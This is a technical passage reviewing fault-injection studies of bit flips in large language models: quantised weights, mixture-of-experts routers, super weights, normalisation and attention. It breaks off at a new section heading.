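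Falcon3-7B was the most resilient of the general-purpose models, with an average loss of 1.00%, compared with 1.92% for Llama3.1-8B and 2.08% for Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because its weights and activations are more widely distributed, so a flip causes a smaller deviation. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the exponent rule, under which a flip in a larger weight produces a larger error unless the weight was already 2 or more in magnitude. Sun and colleagues also compared only one layer, the down projection of block 28, which is in the last block of Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B but not of Llama3.1-8B, which has 32 blocks.

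Sun and colleagues compared five Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and found no clear relationship between size and resilience. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that larger models become increasingly vulnerable to memory faults. Both statements can be true if the first is about the harm from one fault and the second is about the number of faults, since a larger model has more bits to corrupt. However, the size comparison used only multiple-choice tasks, which faults degraded less than other tasks in this study, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

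The evidence on fine-tuning is weaker. Under memory faults, the fine-tuned summariser lost less performance than the general Llama3.1-8B did on the same summaries. Sun and colleagues think fine-tuning may help a model preserve sentence structure and fluency, but one summariser is limited evidence for that explanation.

### Quantised weights and their scales

GPTQ compresses a trained model's weights to a few bits each. Sun and colleagues applied their two-bit memory faults to 4-bit and 8-bit GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-7B and compared them with the BF16 original. Both GPTQ versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy on four multiple-choice datasets. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how much a bit flip can change a small integer.

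That explanation covers only the integers. Sun and colleagues describe flips within the quantised weights and never mention injecting faults into the scales, so their result may not apply to the scales. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) also restricts its faults to the INT8 weights, as does *SANAI* (2026), which leaves out the embedding and output matrices too.

*Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) measures how many weights one flipped bit can affect when the fault may also land in scales and other stored settings. In the query projection of Llama-3-8B, the chosen flip changed one weight without quantisation and 70 with AWQ, a common compression method. Seed-Q is one of several newer methods that store seeds from which the model regenerates its weights. With Seed-Q, a simulated fault affected 16.77 million weights, or 99.99% of the matrix.

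For GPTQ, including the scales would probably not reverse Sun and colleagues' ranking. With one FP16 scale per 128 weights, the scale's top exponent bit is one of 1,040 bits in an 8-bit model and one of 528 in a 4-bit model (ignoring other stored settings). In a BF16 model, one bit in 16 is a top exponent bit, so a random flip is 33 to 65 times more likely to hit this most dangerous kind of bit than in the quantised models. "Nearly 100%" might fall slightly, but the quantised models should still rank well above the BF16 model. This result applies only to single faults, not to a campaign at a high bit error rate.

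### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, each block has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A small linear layer called the router, or gate, chooses them. For a token with hidden vector $h$, the router computes

$$G = \text{softmax}(h\,W_G)$$

which gives one positive weight per expert. The model keeps the $k$ largest, runs those experts, multiplies each one's output by its weight and adds the results. It doesn't run the others.

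This selection is discontinuous. Suppose $k=2$ and the three highest weights are 0.40, 0.21 and 0.20. If an error raises the third to 0.22, the model runs the third expert instead of the second. The two experts may produce quite different outputs, so even a very small error can change the token's vector a lot. An error that leaves the order unchanged only adjusts the proportions in which the experts' outputs are combined.

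Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, measured how much damage can arise this way. OLMoE-1B-7B uses eight of 64 experts per token in each layer. Gu simulated storing its KV cache at 4-bit precision, which disturbed the inputs to its routers. Repeating the disturbed run with the expert choices from an undisturbed run removed about 31% of the extra prediction error. Many of the changed choices helped. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the harm from some changed choices and the benefit from others cancelled by about 90%.

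Rounding the cache disturbs many values slightly, whereas a bit flip may disturb one enormously, so the 31% figure doesn't carry over to soft errors. The same method can still be used for them. An experimenter can fix the expert choices to those of the golden run to separate damage caused by wrong routing from damage caused by wrong values.

#### Faults in the router

Sun and colleagues also injected two-bit memory faults into the routers alone while an MoE model translated German. In 78.6% of runs, the model chose a different expert at least once, and in 47.4% of those runs (about 37% of all runs), at least one output token changed. The translations' scores on two standard measures, BLEU and chrF++, fell by only 2.1% and 1.8%.

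A wrong router weight affects a whole output column, as any wrong weight does, so it alters one expert's score for every token in the prompt and the output. The run counts as changed if this tips even one close decision among hundreds of tokens, which is how the figure can reach 78.6% even though most random flips are mild.

Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues all consider the router highly sensitive. But a random memory fault will seldom hit it, because it makes up less than 0.1% of the weights in the MoE model that Huang and colleagues used. The model that Sun and colleagues tested appears to have only about 690,000 router weights among 18.4 billion, or one in 27,000. Protecting the router would therefore add little overhead, but it would hardly change the average result of a campaign that samples weights uniformly.

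#### Are mixtures more robust than dense models?

Sun and colleagues compared an MoE model with eight experts, two of them active per token, with the dense Llama-3.2-3B. The MoE model was slightly less resilient on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC, but more resilient on translation and question answering.

They attribute both results to the number of passes. In the first pass, a faulty expert handles about a quarter of the prompt's tokens. Attention then spreads the errors to other tokens, which may lead later routers to choose different experts. A multiple-choice question typically needs only that pass. When the model writes a longer answer, each new token has only a two-in-eight chance of using the faulty expert, whereas a dense model uses the faulty weight for every token.

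Huang and colleagues instead found MoE models notably more robust to memory faults, also on multiple-choice questions. They compared Phi-3.5-MoE, which has 41.9 billion parameters, with the dense Phi-3.5-mini. These are the losses from weight faults, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Task and stage where the fault starts | Dense | MoE |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, first token | 0.86 | 0.42 |
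| BoolQ, prefill | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Their explanation is that the model activates only 20% to 30% of its experts on these tasks, so most faults land in weights it never uses. That would mask many faults, but the losses are larger than it would predict. If faults in 70% to 80% of the weights had no effect and the rest did the same harm as in the dense model, the MoE losses would be 20% to 30% of the dense ones, but they are between 48% and 89%. Faults in the attention weights, which every token uses, may account for some of the difference.

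The two explanations also use different quantities. Sun and colleagues count the share of tokens that pass through a given expert, while Huang and colleagues count the share of experts in use. If each token in a 100-token prompt uses two of eight experts and the choices are spread evenly, the chance that no token selects a given expert is $0.75^{100}$, which is effectively zero. Most experts can stay idle through a whole prompt only if routing is strongly skewed towards a few. An experimenter can log which experts the golden run uses to find the idle ones, where a fault can't affect the output because no token selects them.

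Both studies use ARC, so the choice of benchmark doesn't explain the disagreement. The fault models differ (two flips against one), and so do the MoE models. The MoE model that Sun and colleagues cite is a community-made one on Hugging Face that combines eight 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Its router may not behave like the one in Phi-3.5-MoE, which the developer trained along with the experts. Huang and colleagues' comparison is therefore probably the better guide to commercial MoE models, although injecting one fault per run favors the MoE model, which has eleven times as many weights in which a fault could occur.

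### A few weights that matter far more

Averages over random weights can also miss a few extremely important ones. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one particular weight to zero destroys the original Llama-7B's ability to write text. This "super weight" is in the down projection of an early layer. Most of the models examined in the paper have no more than three super weights.

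| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its large activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

The last row comes from a test of how the super weight works. One input to that down projection is unusually large, and the super weight multiplies it into a far larger activation. The layer adds this activation to the residual stream, where it stays at the same position and size through the rest of the model, whatever the prompt. Zeroing the weight shrinks the activation by 75%. Restoring the activation while the weight stays at zero recovers a little over 40% of the lost accuracy, so the smaller activation explains only part of the loss. Without the super weight, the model also gives much more probability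 to words such as "the" and to punctuation.

Bit flips that shrink a value are dangerous in a super weight, though nearly harmless in an ordinary weight. Five of the sixteen possible single-bit flips in a BF16 weight of 0.5 reduce it to about 0.03 or less, which is close to the deletion that Yu and colleagues tested.

A random injection campaign will almost never hit a super weight. Llama-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, so even 13 million random injections would have about a 0.2% chance of hitting its super weight. Super weights therefore can't explain the average losses that Sun and colleagues measured, but they matter for the worst case and for deciding which weights to protect first.

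#### Later tests

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion at the positions Yu and colleagues published for five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, perplexity rose from 13 to nearly 48,000. They also checked whether the important positions depend on the prompt, and found that the same nine positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples.

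In five newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon doesn't apply to all LLMs. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that size alone doesn't identify a super weight. Yu and colleagues found theirs by looking for activation spikes, and had already shown that thousands of weights of similar or larger size barely matter. The five newer models may have super weights in positions that nobody zeroed.

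Multiple-choice scores can miss severe damage to a model. In one of the confirmed cases, deleting two weights from OLMo-7B raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, yet it still answered 60.5% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, down from 73.3%. A model that can no longer write a sentence can still pick the likeliest of four options. This weakens any evidence of resilience that comes only from multiple-choice tasks, including Sun and colleagues' results on quantisation and model size.

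MoE models have a related weakness. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its GSM8K score from 89.61% to 42.38%, while removing randomly chosen experts had no noticeable effect. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of 15,677 experts cut the average over five reasoning and coding tests from 75.64% to 1.81%. These experts create the same kind of huge, persistent activation as a super weight. Even if an MoE model masks faults in idle experts, that doesn't protect it from a fault in one of these few.

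In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a post on the blog of the company Ceramic, Andrew Wesel (2025) searched the experts of MoE models for super weights, which are single critical weights. Wesel found them in only one of the models tested, Qwen3-MoE, in the same three experts that Su and colleagues had identified. Wesel suggests that most MoE models lack super weights because training spreads the work across experts. The test was informal, and Wesel doubts that the method finds the source of every spike. Some spikes also appeared with one demonstration prompt but vanished in the average over 100 varied prompts, so an experimenter who wants to target super weights should search with many prompts and confirm each candidate by deleting it.

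Deliberate searches show the same gap between average and worst cases in quantised models. *SBFA* (2025) lists 15 bits in the BF16 version of Qwen3-4B, and three in the INT8 version, where a single flip pushes accuracy on MMLU below a critical threshold. These are only the bits that its search found, and the distorted outputs in Sun and colleagues' study suggest that a BF16 model has far more. The INT8 result is more surprising because no flip there can create an extreme weight. The INT8 weights contain about 32 billion bits, so a random flip would hit one of those three about once in ten billion tries. A model can therefore appear almost perfectly resilient to random faults even if a single flip can ruin it, so targeted injections into known critical weights need their own row in the results, separate from the random average.

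## What does a fault in an activation do, given residual connections and normalisation?

Unlike a wrong weight, which affects every token that passes through its layer, a wrong activation begins as one number in one token's vector. The harm depends on how the block then processes that vector. The residual addition carries the error forward unchanged, while normalisation rescales it together with every other number in the vector.

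### Where the hook acts

Most current LLMs use pre-norm blocks, which normalise the input to each branch and leave the stream itself alone:

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x))$$

$$x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x'))$$

The bare $x$ and $x'$ on the right form the identity path, so called because nothing multiplies or transforms them.

An output hook on the attention output projection (o_proj) or the down projection (down_proj) corrupts a branch's output before it is added to the residual stream. A hook on the whole block's output corrupts the stream after the addition. An error of fixed size would change the sum by the same amount at either point, but the error from a bit flip depends on the value it hits. Suppose down_proj outputs 0.02, which will be added to a stream entry of 3. Flipping the top exponent bit of the 0.02 in FP16 turns it into about 1,311. Flipping the same bit after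 the addition turns 3.02 into about 0.00003, an error of about 3.

A hook on a normalisation's output corrupts the branch's input and leaves the identity path clean. A pre-hook, which acts on a module's input, can corrupt the identity path by accident. In Hugging Face's Llama code, the block saves the residual stream for the later addition without copying it, so a pre-hook that edits the normalisation's input in place corrupts both the branch and the identity path. A pre-hook that returns an edited copy corrupts only the branch.

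Few campaigns inject faults into the residual addition. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for example, zeroes groups of four neighbouring numbers in the inputs to matrix products and keeps the normalisations, nonlinearities and residual additions fault-free.

### Before or after the nonlinearity

Llama's MLP applies the SiLU function, $\sigma(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, to the gate projection's output. SiLU passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into zero. If a bit flip before SiLU changes a gate value from −0.5 to −32,768, SiLU returns 0 instead of −0.19, and the fault has almost no effect. If the same flip changes +0.5 to 32,768, SiLU passes the faulty value through. If the hook acts just after SiLU, the flip turns −0.19 into about −12,400.

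OPT uses the simpler ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the expected error for ReLU and finds the same asymmetry. Large positive errors pass through in full, but a negative error can reduce the output by no more than its original value.

The up projection has no nonlinearity of its own, but the block multiplies its output by the gate's output. If one up-projection output has an error of 10,000, the gate factor is 0.1 and the down-projection weights are about 0.02, the MLP adds a smaller error of roughly $10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.02 = 20$ to every entry of the residual stream.

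### The identity path

Once an error $\delta$ is in the stream, the next block computes $x + \delta + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x+\delta))$. The $\delta$ passes on by addition alone. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a method for locating bit flips in LLMs, models this step as

$$\delta_{\ell+1} = \delta_\ell + J_\ell\,\delta_\ell$$

where $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of block $\ell$'s branches, a matrix that gives the change in each output per small change in each input. The first term is the identity path. The second is the branches' reaction, which can enlarge the error or partly cancel it.

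This linear formula works best for small errors. Flipping a top exponent bit usually causes an error far too large for the formula, and the normalisation at the start of each branch then matters more.

### RMSNorm with one corrupted entry

RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square (RMS) of the whole vector. Leaving out the learned weights and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

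$$\text{Norm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2}}$$

A vector with $d = 4{,}096$ entries, all equal to 1, has an RMS of 1, so normalisation leaves it unchanged. If a fault changes one entry to 10,000, the mean square becomes $(4{,}095 + 10^8)/4{,}096 \approx 24{,}415$ and the RMS rises to about 156. Normalisation then scales the corrupted entry to $10{,}000/156 \approx 64$ and every other entry to $1/156 \approx 0.0064$.

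| Corrupted entry | RMS | That entry after RMSNorm | Every other entry after RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 54 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 15.7 | 63.9 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 156 | 64.0 | 0.0064 |

After normalisation, no entry can exceed $\sqrt{4{,}096} = 64$, however large the error. But a large error also makes normalisation shrink all the other entries, which becomes serious once the error is about 64 times the size of a typical entry.

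The 10,000 also stays in the stream, since the block normalises only the branch's input. Later blocks can't remove it, because normalisation caps the inputs to their branches and so limits how much they can add to the stream. The outlier is therefore present at every later normalisation. After the last block, lm_head receives one entry near 64 and thousands near zero, so the scores at that position depend mostly on one column of its weights and hardly at all on the prompt.

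In BF16, a bit flip can instead make the normalisation overflow. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives $1.7\times10^{38}$, whose square overflows even in FP32, which most implementations use for this step. The RMS becomes infinite, and dividing by it sets every finite entry to zero. An infinity or NaN already in the stream does more damage, because NaN reaches the branch and the block then adds the branch's output back to the stream.

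### Does normalisation mask faults or spread them?

Sun and colleagues write that normalisation masked the up-projection fault they traced in block 10. Xie and colleagues found in *ReaLM* that a single error before normalisation drastically changed the other elements after it. Both results are consistent with the arithmetic above.

In the up-projection example, every stream entry of 1 picked up an error of about +20 or −20. The RMS is then about 20, so the normalised entries are all close to 1 or −1. These are ordinary sizes, but about 95% of each entry is error. Sun and colleagues show the fault's progress by mapping tensor values on a logarithmic colour scale, where extremely large values stand out. After normalisation, a vector like this one would look normal on such a map, although the token's original content would be nearly gone.

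Normalisation treats each token's vector separately, so it doesn't spread the error to other tokens. This probably explains why computation faults did little harm on average in Sun and colleagues' study better than any repair by normalisation does. It offers little protection when the damaged token produces the answer, as in Huang and colleagues' first-token tests.

### ReaLM's sensitive components

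Xie and colleagues compared the components of OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B by flipping bit 30 in the INT32 results of matrix multiplications. They targeted one type of component at a time, across all layers, and raised the bit error rate. The attention output projection and the MLP's last projection (FC2 in OPT, down_proj in LLaMA) were significantly more sensitive than the rest. These two projections were also the most sensitive when errors occurred during decoding, in tests on summarisation and school mathematics.

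Both of these projections write to the residual stream, so their errors next pass through a normalisation. Xie and colleagues say that a large error in the other components changes only a localised set of elements. They add that hidden states in LLMs normally contain a few outliers, which dominate the normalisation's statistics, and that a large error acts as another outlier.

Their setup has a confound. The key projection's output is converted back to INT8, which caps the size of any error, while the attention output projection's result stays in floating point. This cap could make the key projection more robust than the attention output projection, whether or not a normalisation comes next.

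The comparison between layers injected errors into all components of one block at a time. The blocks behaved similarly, though the earlier ones were somewhat more vulnerable.

### A few large errors or many small ones?

Xie and colleagues held the total error constant in tests on OPT-1.3B and found that the attention output projection tolerated it only when it was split into many small errors. RMSNorm gives the same ordering because it squares each entry, so one large error raises the denominator far more than many small errors with the same sum. (OPT uses LayerNorm, whose denominator behaves similarly.) Adding 10,000 to a single entry of the vector of ones shrinks the untouched entries to 0.0064. Splitting that total into 100 errors of 100 shrinks them to about 0.06, and splitting it into 2,500 errors of 4 shrinks them only to about 0.25.

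The INT8 cap could explain why medium-sized errors harmed the key projection most. No INT8 error can exceed 255 steps, so a single error of 10,000 steps loses almost all its size, while a hundred errors of 100 steps each can keep most of theirs. Ten thousand errors of one step each resemble the rounding noise that a quantised model already tolerates.

Xie and colleagues used these patterns to decide when an accelerator should redo a calculation. Their circuit counts the errors above a size threshold and triggers a recomputation only if there are too many. For the key projection in OPT-1.3B at 0.72 volts, this cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29. In a fault injection experiment, the total error is therefore hard to interpret without the number of errors that produced it.

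### LLMFI's results by layer

Huang and colleagues injected single computation faults into FP16 activations at the first-token stage, varying the block while holding the submodule, position and bit fixed. Accuracy was about the same whichever block had the fault, except in the last three or four, where it was lower. On ARC, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.20% without faults, between 81.26% and 82.21% with a fault in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with one in any of the last three.

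They conclude that intermediate computations correct earlier faults through the combined effect of nonlinearities and residual connections. If so, the correction is modest. An early fault still causes a loss of 3.0 to 3.9 points, compared with 4.8 to 5.0 for a late one, so most of the damage persists through as many as 31 further blocks, as one would expect for large errors given the identity path.

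This depth pattern is the reverse of ReaLM's, but the two experiments differ in ways that could explain the reversal. Xie and colleagues corrupted the processing of whole prompts, where an early error has more attention layers through which to reach other tokens. At the first-token stage the model processes a single token, so an error can't spread this way. The number format matters too. The error from a floating-point bit flip grows with the value it hits, and later blocks typically write larger values to the residual stream, so a late flip often causes a bigger error. Adding an error of the same fixed size in each block would separate the effect of depth from that of error size.

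Chai and colleagues injected instruction-level faults and found scattered peaks, which fit neither pattern. In their experiments, the hardware instruction determined the form of each error, so their layer curve isn't directly comparable with the other two.

### LLMFI's results by submodule

Huang and colleagues found that, within the last block, the combined gate and up projection was the most robust submodule on BoolQ. The query, key and value projection and the normalisation ranked in between, and down_proj was the least robust in all three models. The table also gives each model's fault-free score and the factor by which down_proj narrows the vector.

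| Model | Fault-free | Fault in down_proj | Loss (points) | Narrowing factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.00% | 76.78% | 7.22 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 82.13% | 72.13% | 10.00 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 85.01% | 74.58% | 10.43 | 8.0 |

Their explanation is that widening a vector spreads a disturbance over more numbers and averages it out, while narrowing concentrates it. But the narrowing factor predicts the losses poorly. Phi and DeepSeek narrow by the same factor, yet their losses differ by nearly 3 points. Gemma narrows three times as much as DeepSeek and loses about the same.

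The order of events is also a problem. LLMFI's hook corrupts a layer's output, so a fault in down_proj enters after the narrowing. Errors in the gate and up outputs do pass through the narrowing, and they did the least harm.

A weaker version of the argument still holds. One wrong number among Phi's 16,384 gate and up outputs is a smaller share of the vector than one among 3,072. But this depends on the output's width, not on whether the output is narrower than the input.

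### Narrowing or normalisation?

Both explanations predict that the down projection (down_proj) is vulnerable to faults. They make different predictions about the attention output projection (o_proj), which in most models has equal input and output dimensions and writes to the residual stream. If narrowing is the cause, o_proj should be clearly more robust than down_proj, but if the next normalisation is the cause, the two should be about equally vulnerable.

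Xie and colleagues looked for the supply voltage at which each component of LLaMA-3-8B used the least energy, including the energy needed to redo computations with serious errors. Lower voltages cause more errors, so sensitive components need higher voltages. The normal voltage was 0.9 V.

| Projection | Inputs → outputs | Writes to the stream | Narrowing predicts | Normalisation predicts | Best voltage |
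|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 14,336 → 4,096 | yes | weak | weak | 0.83 |
| Attention output | 4,096 → 4,096 | yes | middling | weak | 0.83 |
| Query | 4,096 → 4,096 | no | middling | robust | 0.71 |
| Key | 4,096 → 1,024 | no | weak | robust | 0.72 |
| Value | 4,096 → 1,024 | no | weak | robust | 0.70 |
| Gate | 4,096 → 14,336 | no | robust | robust | 0.78 |
| Up | 4,096 → 14,336 | no | robust | robust | 0.77 |

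Narrowing can't explain why the best voltage differs between matrices. The query and attention output matrices have the same shape, but their best voltages are far apart. The key and value projections tolerate low voltages even though they narrow the vector more than down_proj does. The normalisation explanation fits better, although the INT8 cap could also be protecting the query, key and value projections.

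#### The value projection

In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) offer a third rule, under which a layer is critical if no activation function or scaling operation comes between it and the next linear layer. Testing GPT-J-6B on question answering in FP16, they clipped abnormal values in every linear layer except one, injected faults throughout, and counted the wrong answers that remained. The SDC rate was 0.29% to 0.38% when the unclipped layer was the query, key or first MLP projection, and 0.75% to 1.82% when it was the value, attention output or last MLP projection.

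Their rule and the normalisation account disagree about the value projection. It doesn't write to the stream, and in ReaLM it was the most robust projection in both OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-3-8B. In *FT2* it is critical. The FP16 model has no INT8 step to cap a large error, so the cap probably accounts for at least part of the value projection's good showing in ReaLM. Without a cap, a large error in a value can pass through attention's weighted average and the output projection and reach the stream anyway. (Query and key errors meet a softmax first, which limits them in a different way.)

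Sun, Zhu and colleagues also treat up_proj as critical and gate_proj as not critical, which matches the SiLU arithmetic. This seems to conflict with LLMFI, where the fused gate and up projection tolerated faults best, but the two studies measured different things. A layer can need its own protection even if a random fault there seldom changes an answer.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues rank NaN as less dangerous than a huge finite number, but only because their method replaces each NaN with zero. A zero in a branch's output loses a single update, because the identity path still carries everything that earlier blocks added. Without the replacement, the NaN would enter the residual stream and stay there. Huge values are also more common than NaNs in the critical layers. Flipping the top exponent bit gives NaN when a value is between 1 and 2 in magnitude, and the critical layers' outputs mostly lie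 between −1 and 1. The query, key and first MLP projections produce many more values in the range that gives NaN.

#### Rotating the outliers away

*CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as ReaLM, comes closest to a direct test. It studies a Minecraft agent in which an LLM plans the subtasks and a much smaller transformer controls the movements. In the planner, the attention output and down projections, which are followed by a normalisation, were noticeably more vulnerable to faults than the components that are not. In the controller, whose activations contain no extreme outliers, the components differed only slightly. Both models ran with INT8 inputs, so if the cap alone made the key projection look robust, the controller should have shown a similar gap.

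They then multiplied the planner's attention output and down projections by a Hadamard matrix, a rotation that spreads each outlier over all the dimensions. They changed the next layers to match, so the fault-free output stayed the same. At a BER of $2\times10^{-5}$, success rates on two tasks rose by 43 and 40 points. The matrices kept their shapes, so the gain can't come from narrowing.

Xie, Wan and colleagues' explanation, that rotation stops an error from skewing the normalisation, is harder to accept in full, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and therefore its RMS. For example, a stream with one entry of 1,000 and 4,095 entries of 1 has an RMS of 15.7, and an ideal rotation gives every entry a magnitude of about 15.7. An error of 100 in an ordinary entry changes the RMS by less than 1% with or without the rotation.

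Something else must contribute, possibly the integer scale. If rotation also evens out the largest weights, each INT8 step represents a smaller real value, so flipping a bit in the result causes a smaller error. Measuring the real size of the injected errors before and after rotation would test this.

#### Is o_proj really as weak as down_proj?

ReaLM's voltages show no difference between o_proj and down_proj, but Huang and colleagues' protection experiments hint at one. Running only Phi's down projections in INT8 reduced the loss caused by first-token computation faults by 60% on ARC (from 3.44 points to 1.38) and by 74% on BoolQ (from 4.65 to 1.19). Protecting both o_proj and down_proj with checksums, which detect a wrong matrix product by comparing sums, removed between 80% and 90% of the loss across four benchmarks and three models.

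If the two experiments used a similar mix of faults, o_proj can account for at most about 30% of Phi's loss on ARC and 16% on BoolQ, well below down_proj's share. This evidence is indirect, and it still doesn't support the narrowing explanation. Flipping bit 30 changes every integer result by the same amount, while the effect of a floating-point flip scales with the value it hits. If down_proj produces larger outputs than o_proj in Phi, it would look more vulnerable than o_proj under FP16 flips but not under INT32 flips.

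### An experiment that would decide

A fair test needs one FP16 model with no INT8 steps, and faults in o_proj and down_proj at the same block, token and stream entry. The experimenter first flips the same bit in each output, then repeats the runs with a fixed error, such as 1,000, added to each. If the two faults differ in harm with flips but not with fixed errors, the difference comes from the size of the values. With fixed errors, the faults differ only in whether that block's MLP reads the damaged stream, so a large remaining difference would suggest that the MLP is responsible. Adding the same fixed error to the query, key and value outputs would then show how much harm depends on writing directly to the stream when no component has a cap.

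Testing normalisation itself requires replaying the faulty run twice, each time with part of each normalised vector repaired. The first replay leaves the corrupted entry at its normalised value, such as 64, and restores the other entries to their golden-run values. The second restores only the corrupted entry and leaves the others shrunken. If only the first replay recovers the lost accuracy, shrinkage is the cause, as Xie and colleagues propose. If only the second does, the outlier alone is the cause. The repair has to cover every later normalisation for that token, including the final one before lm_head, because the error stays in the residual stream.

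## Where inside attention can a fault be placed?

Attention is the only part of a block that moves information between tokens, so it determines how far an error in one token's vector can spread. Most of the campaigns described so far don't corrupt the inside of attention directly. Sun and colleagues injected faults into the linear layers around it, and the hooks that Huang and colleagues use act on modules such as qkv_proj or on the attention layer as a whole. A fault can also be placed at several points between the projections and the layer's output, and the same bit flip can have very different effects at each.

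### The injection points in order

The table shows how far one wrong number spreads within a single layer when a Llama-type model processes a whole prompt. Later layers can spread the error to later tokens. In BERT-type models, where tokens also attend to later ones, a wrong key or value reaches the whole prompt within the same layer.

| Injection point | Tokens affected | Heads affected |
|---|---|---|
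| Query of token $t$, before or after rotary encoding | $t$ | one |
| Key of token $t$, before or after rotary encoding | $t$ and all later tokens | one, or all that share the key |
| Value of token $t$ | $t$ and all later tokens | one, or all that share the value |
| Score between token $t$ and an earlier token | $t$ | one |
| Mask entry in the row for token $t$ | $t$ | usually all |
| Softmax weight in the row for token $t$ | $t$ | one |
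| One head's output for token $t$ | $t$ | one |

An output hook on the projections can change the queries, keys and values. Most current models then apply rotary encoding to the queries and keys, which encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle $\theta$ that depends on it. An error $\delta$ in one number before the rotation becomes errors of $\delta\cos\theta$ and $\delta\sin\theta$ in two numbers. A fault injected after the rotation affects only one number. In a key, it also matches an error in the KV cache, which normally stores keys after rotation. Qwen3 normalises each query and key before rotating it, which limits the size of a huge error from the projection but not of one injected after the normalisation.

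Hugging Face's Llama code applies the rotary encoding in a plain function, and hooks attach only to modules. A separate module computes the sines and cosines, but recent versions run it once and pass the result to every layer, so a fault injected there affects the whole model. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* avoids this problem by injecting faults only into the matrix products of the attention and feed-forward layers and keeping the rotary encoding fault-free.

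The mask stops a token from attending to later ones. Many implementations add 0 to each permitted score and a huge negative number, such as −65,504 in FP16, to each forbidden one. Of the sixteen possible single-bit flips in a forbidden entry, three matter. Flipping the sign gives +65,504, which directs all of the token's attention to the forbidden token. Flipping the top exponent bit gives about −1, which leaves the forbidden token's score close to normal. Flipping the lowest exponent bit gives NaN. In a permitted entry, no flip can add more than 2 to the score. Models often build one mask and reuse it in every layer, so a wrong entry can recur in each one.

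The last injection point is easy to reach with a pre-hook on o_proj. The hook receives the outputs of all the heads side by side, so if each head outputs 128 numbers, the first 128 belong to the first head.

### What softmax does to an error

Suppose a token attends to four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the four value vectors hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one feature, the head's output for that feature is 1.51.

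| Fault | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 1.51 |
| Third score becomes 3 | 0.24, 0.09, 0.66, 0.01 | 2.44 |
| Third score becomes 30,000 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Third score becomes −30,000 | 0.71, 0.26, 0, 0.04 | 1.36 |
| Third score becomes infinite | all NaN | NaN |
| Top exponent bit of the third weight flips (FP16) | 0.64, 0.24, 5,711, 0.03 | about 17,000 |
| Third value becomes 30,000 | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 2,616 |

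When the third score rises to 30,000, all the weight moves to the third token. The head then outputs that token's value, 3, and loses the contributions of the other three tokens. A check for unusually large outputs would miss this fault because 3 is an ordinary value.

The damage also levels off early. Raising the third token's score by 3 gives it 66% of the weight, and raising it by 10 gives it 99.95%, so an error of 10 does about as much harm as one of 30,000. Lowering the score can remove at most the 9% the token already had.

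*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) maps how faults spread between the parts of a transformer, and lists softmax among the operations that limit them because it reduces large shifts. This is true of the output's size, but a modest error in an attention score can still replace most of the output's content.

A score of plus infinity, unlike a finite one, turns every weight in its row into NaN. To avoid overflow, implementations first subtract the row's largest score from all of its scores, and infinity minus infinity is NaN. This makes the total NaN, and every weight is divided by that total. A score of minus infinity gives its token a weight of zero.

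Softmax doesn't limit errors in the values, because a wrong value is only multiplied by its weight. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) targets values instead of keys for this reason. A wrong softmax weight is just as dangerous, because nothing normalises the weights again. An experimenter who reports a fault "in the attention matrix" therefore needs to say whether it was injected before or after the softmax.

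When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into matrix instructions during training, flipping one of bits 10 to 13 in the kernel that appears to compute the attention scores raised the largest score to between 3,000 and $3\times10^{20}$. They expect such scores to put nearly all the weight on one token, though they didn't measure the weights. The training loss hardly changed, which is consistent with an output that is wrong but still in range.

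### ATTNChecker

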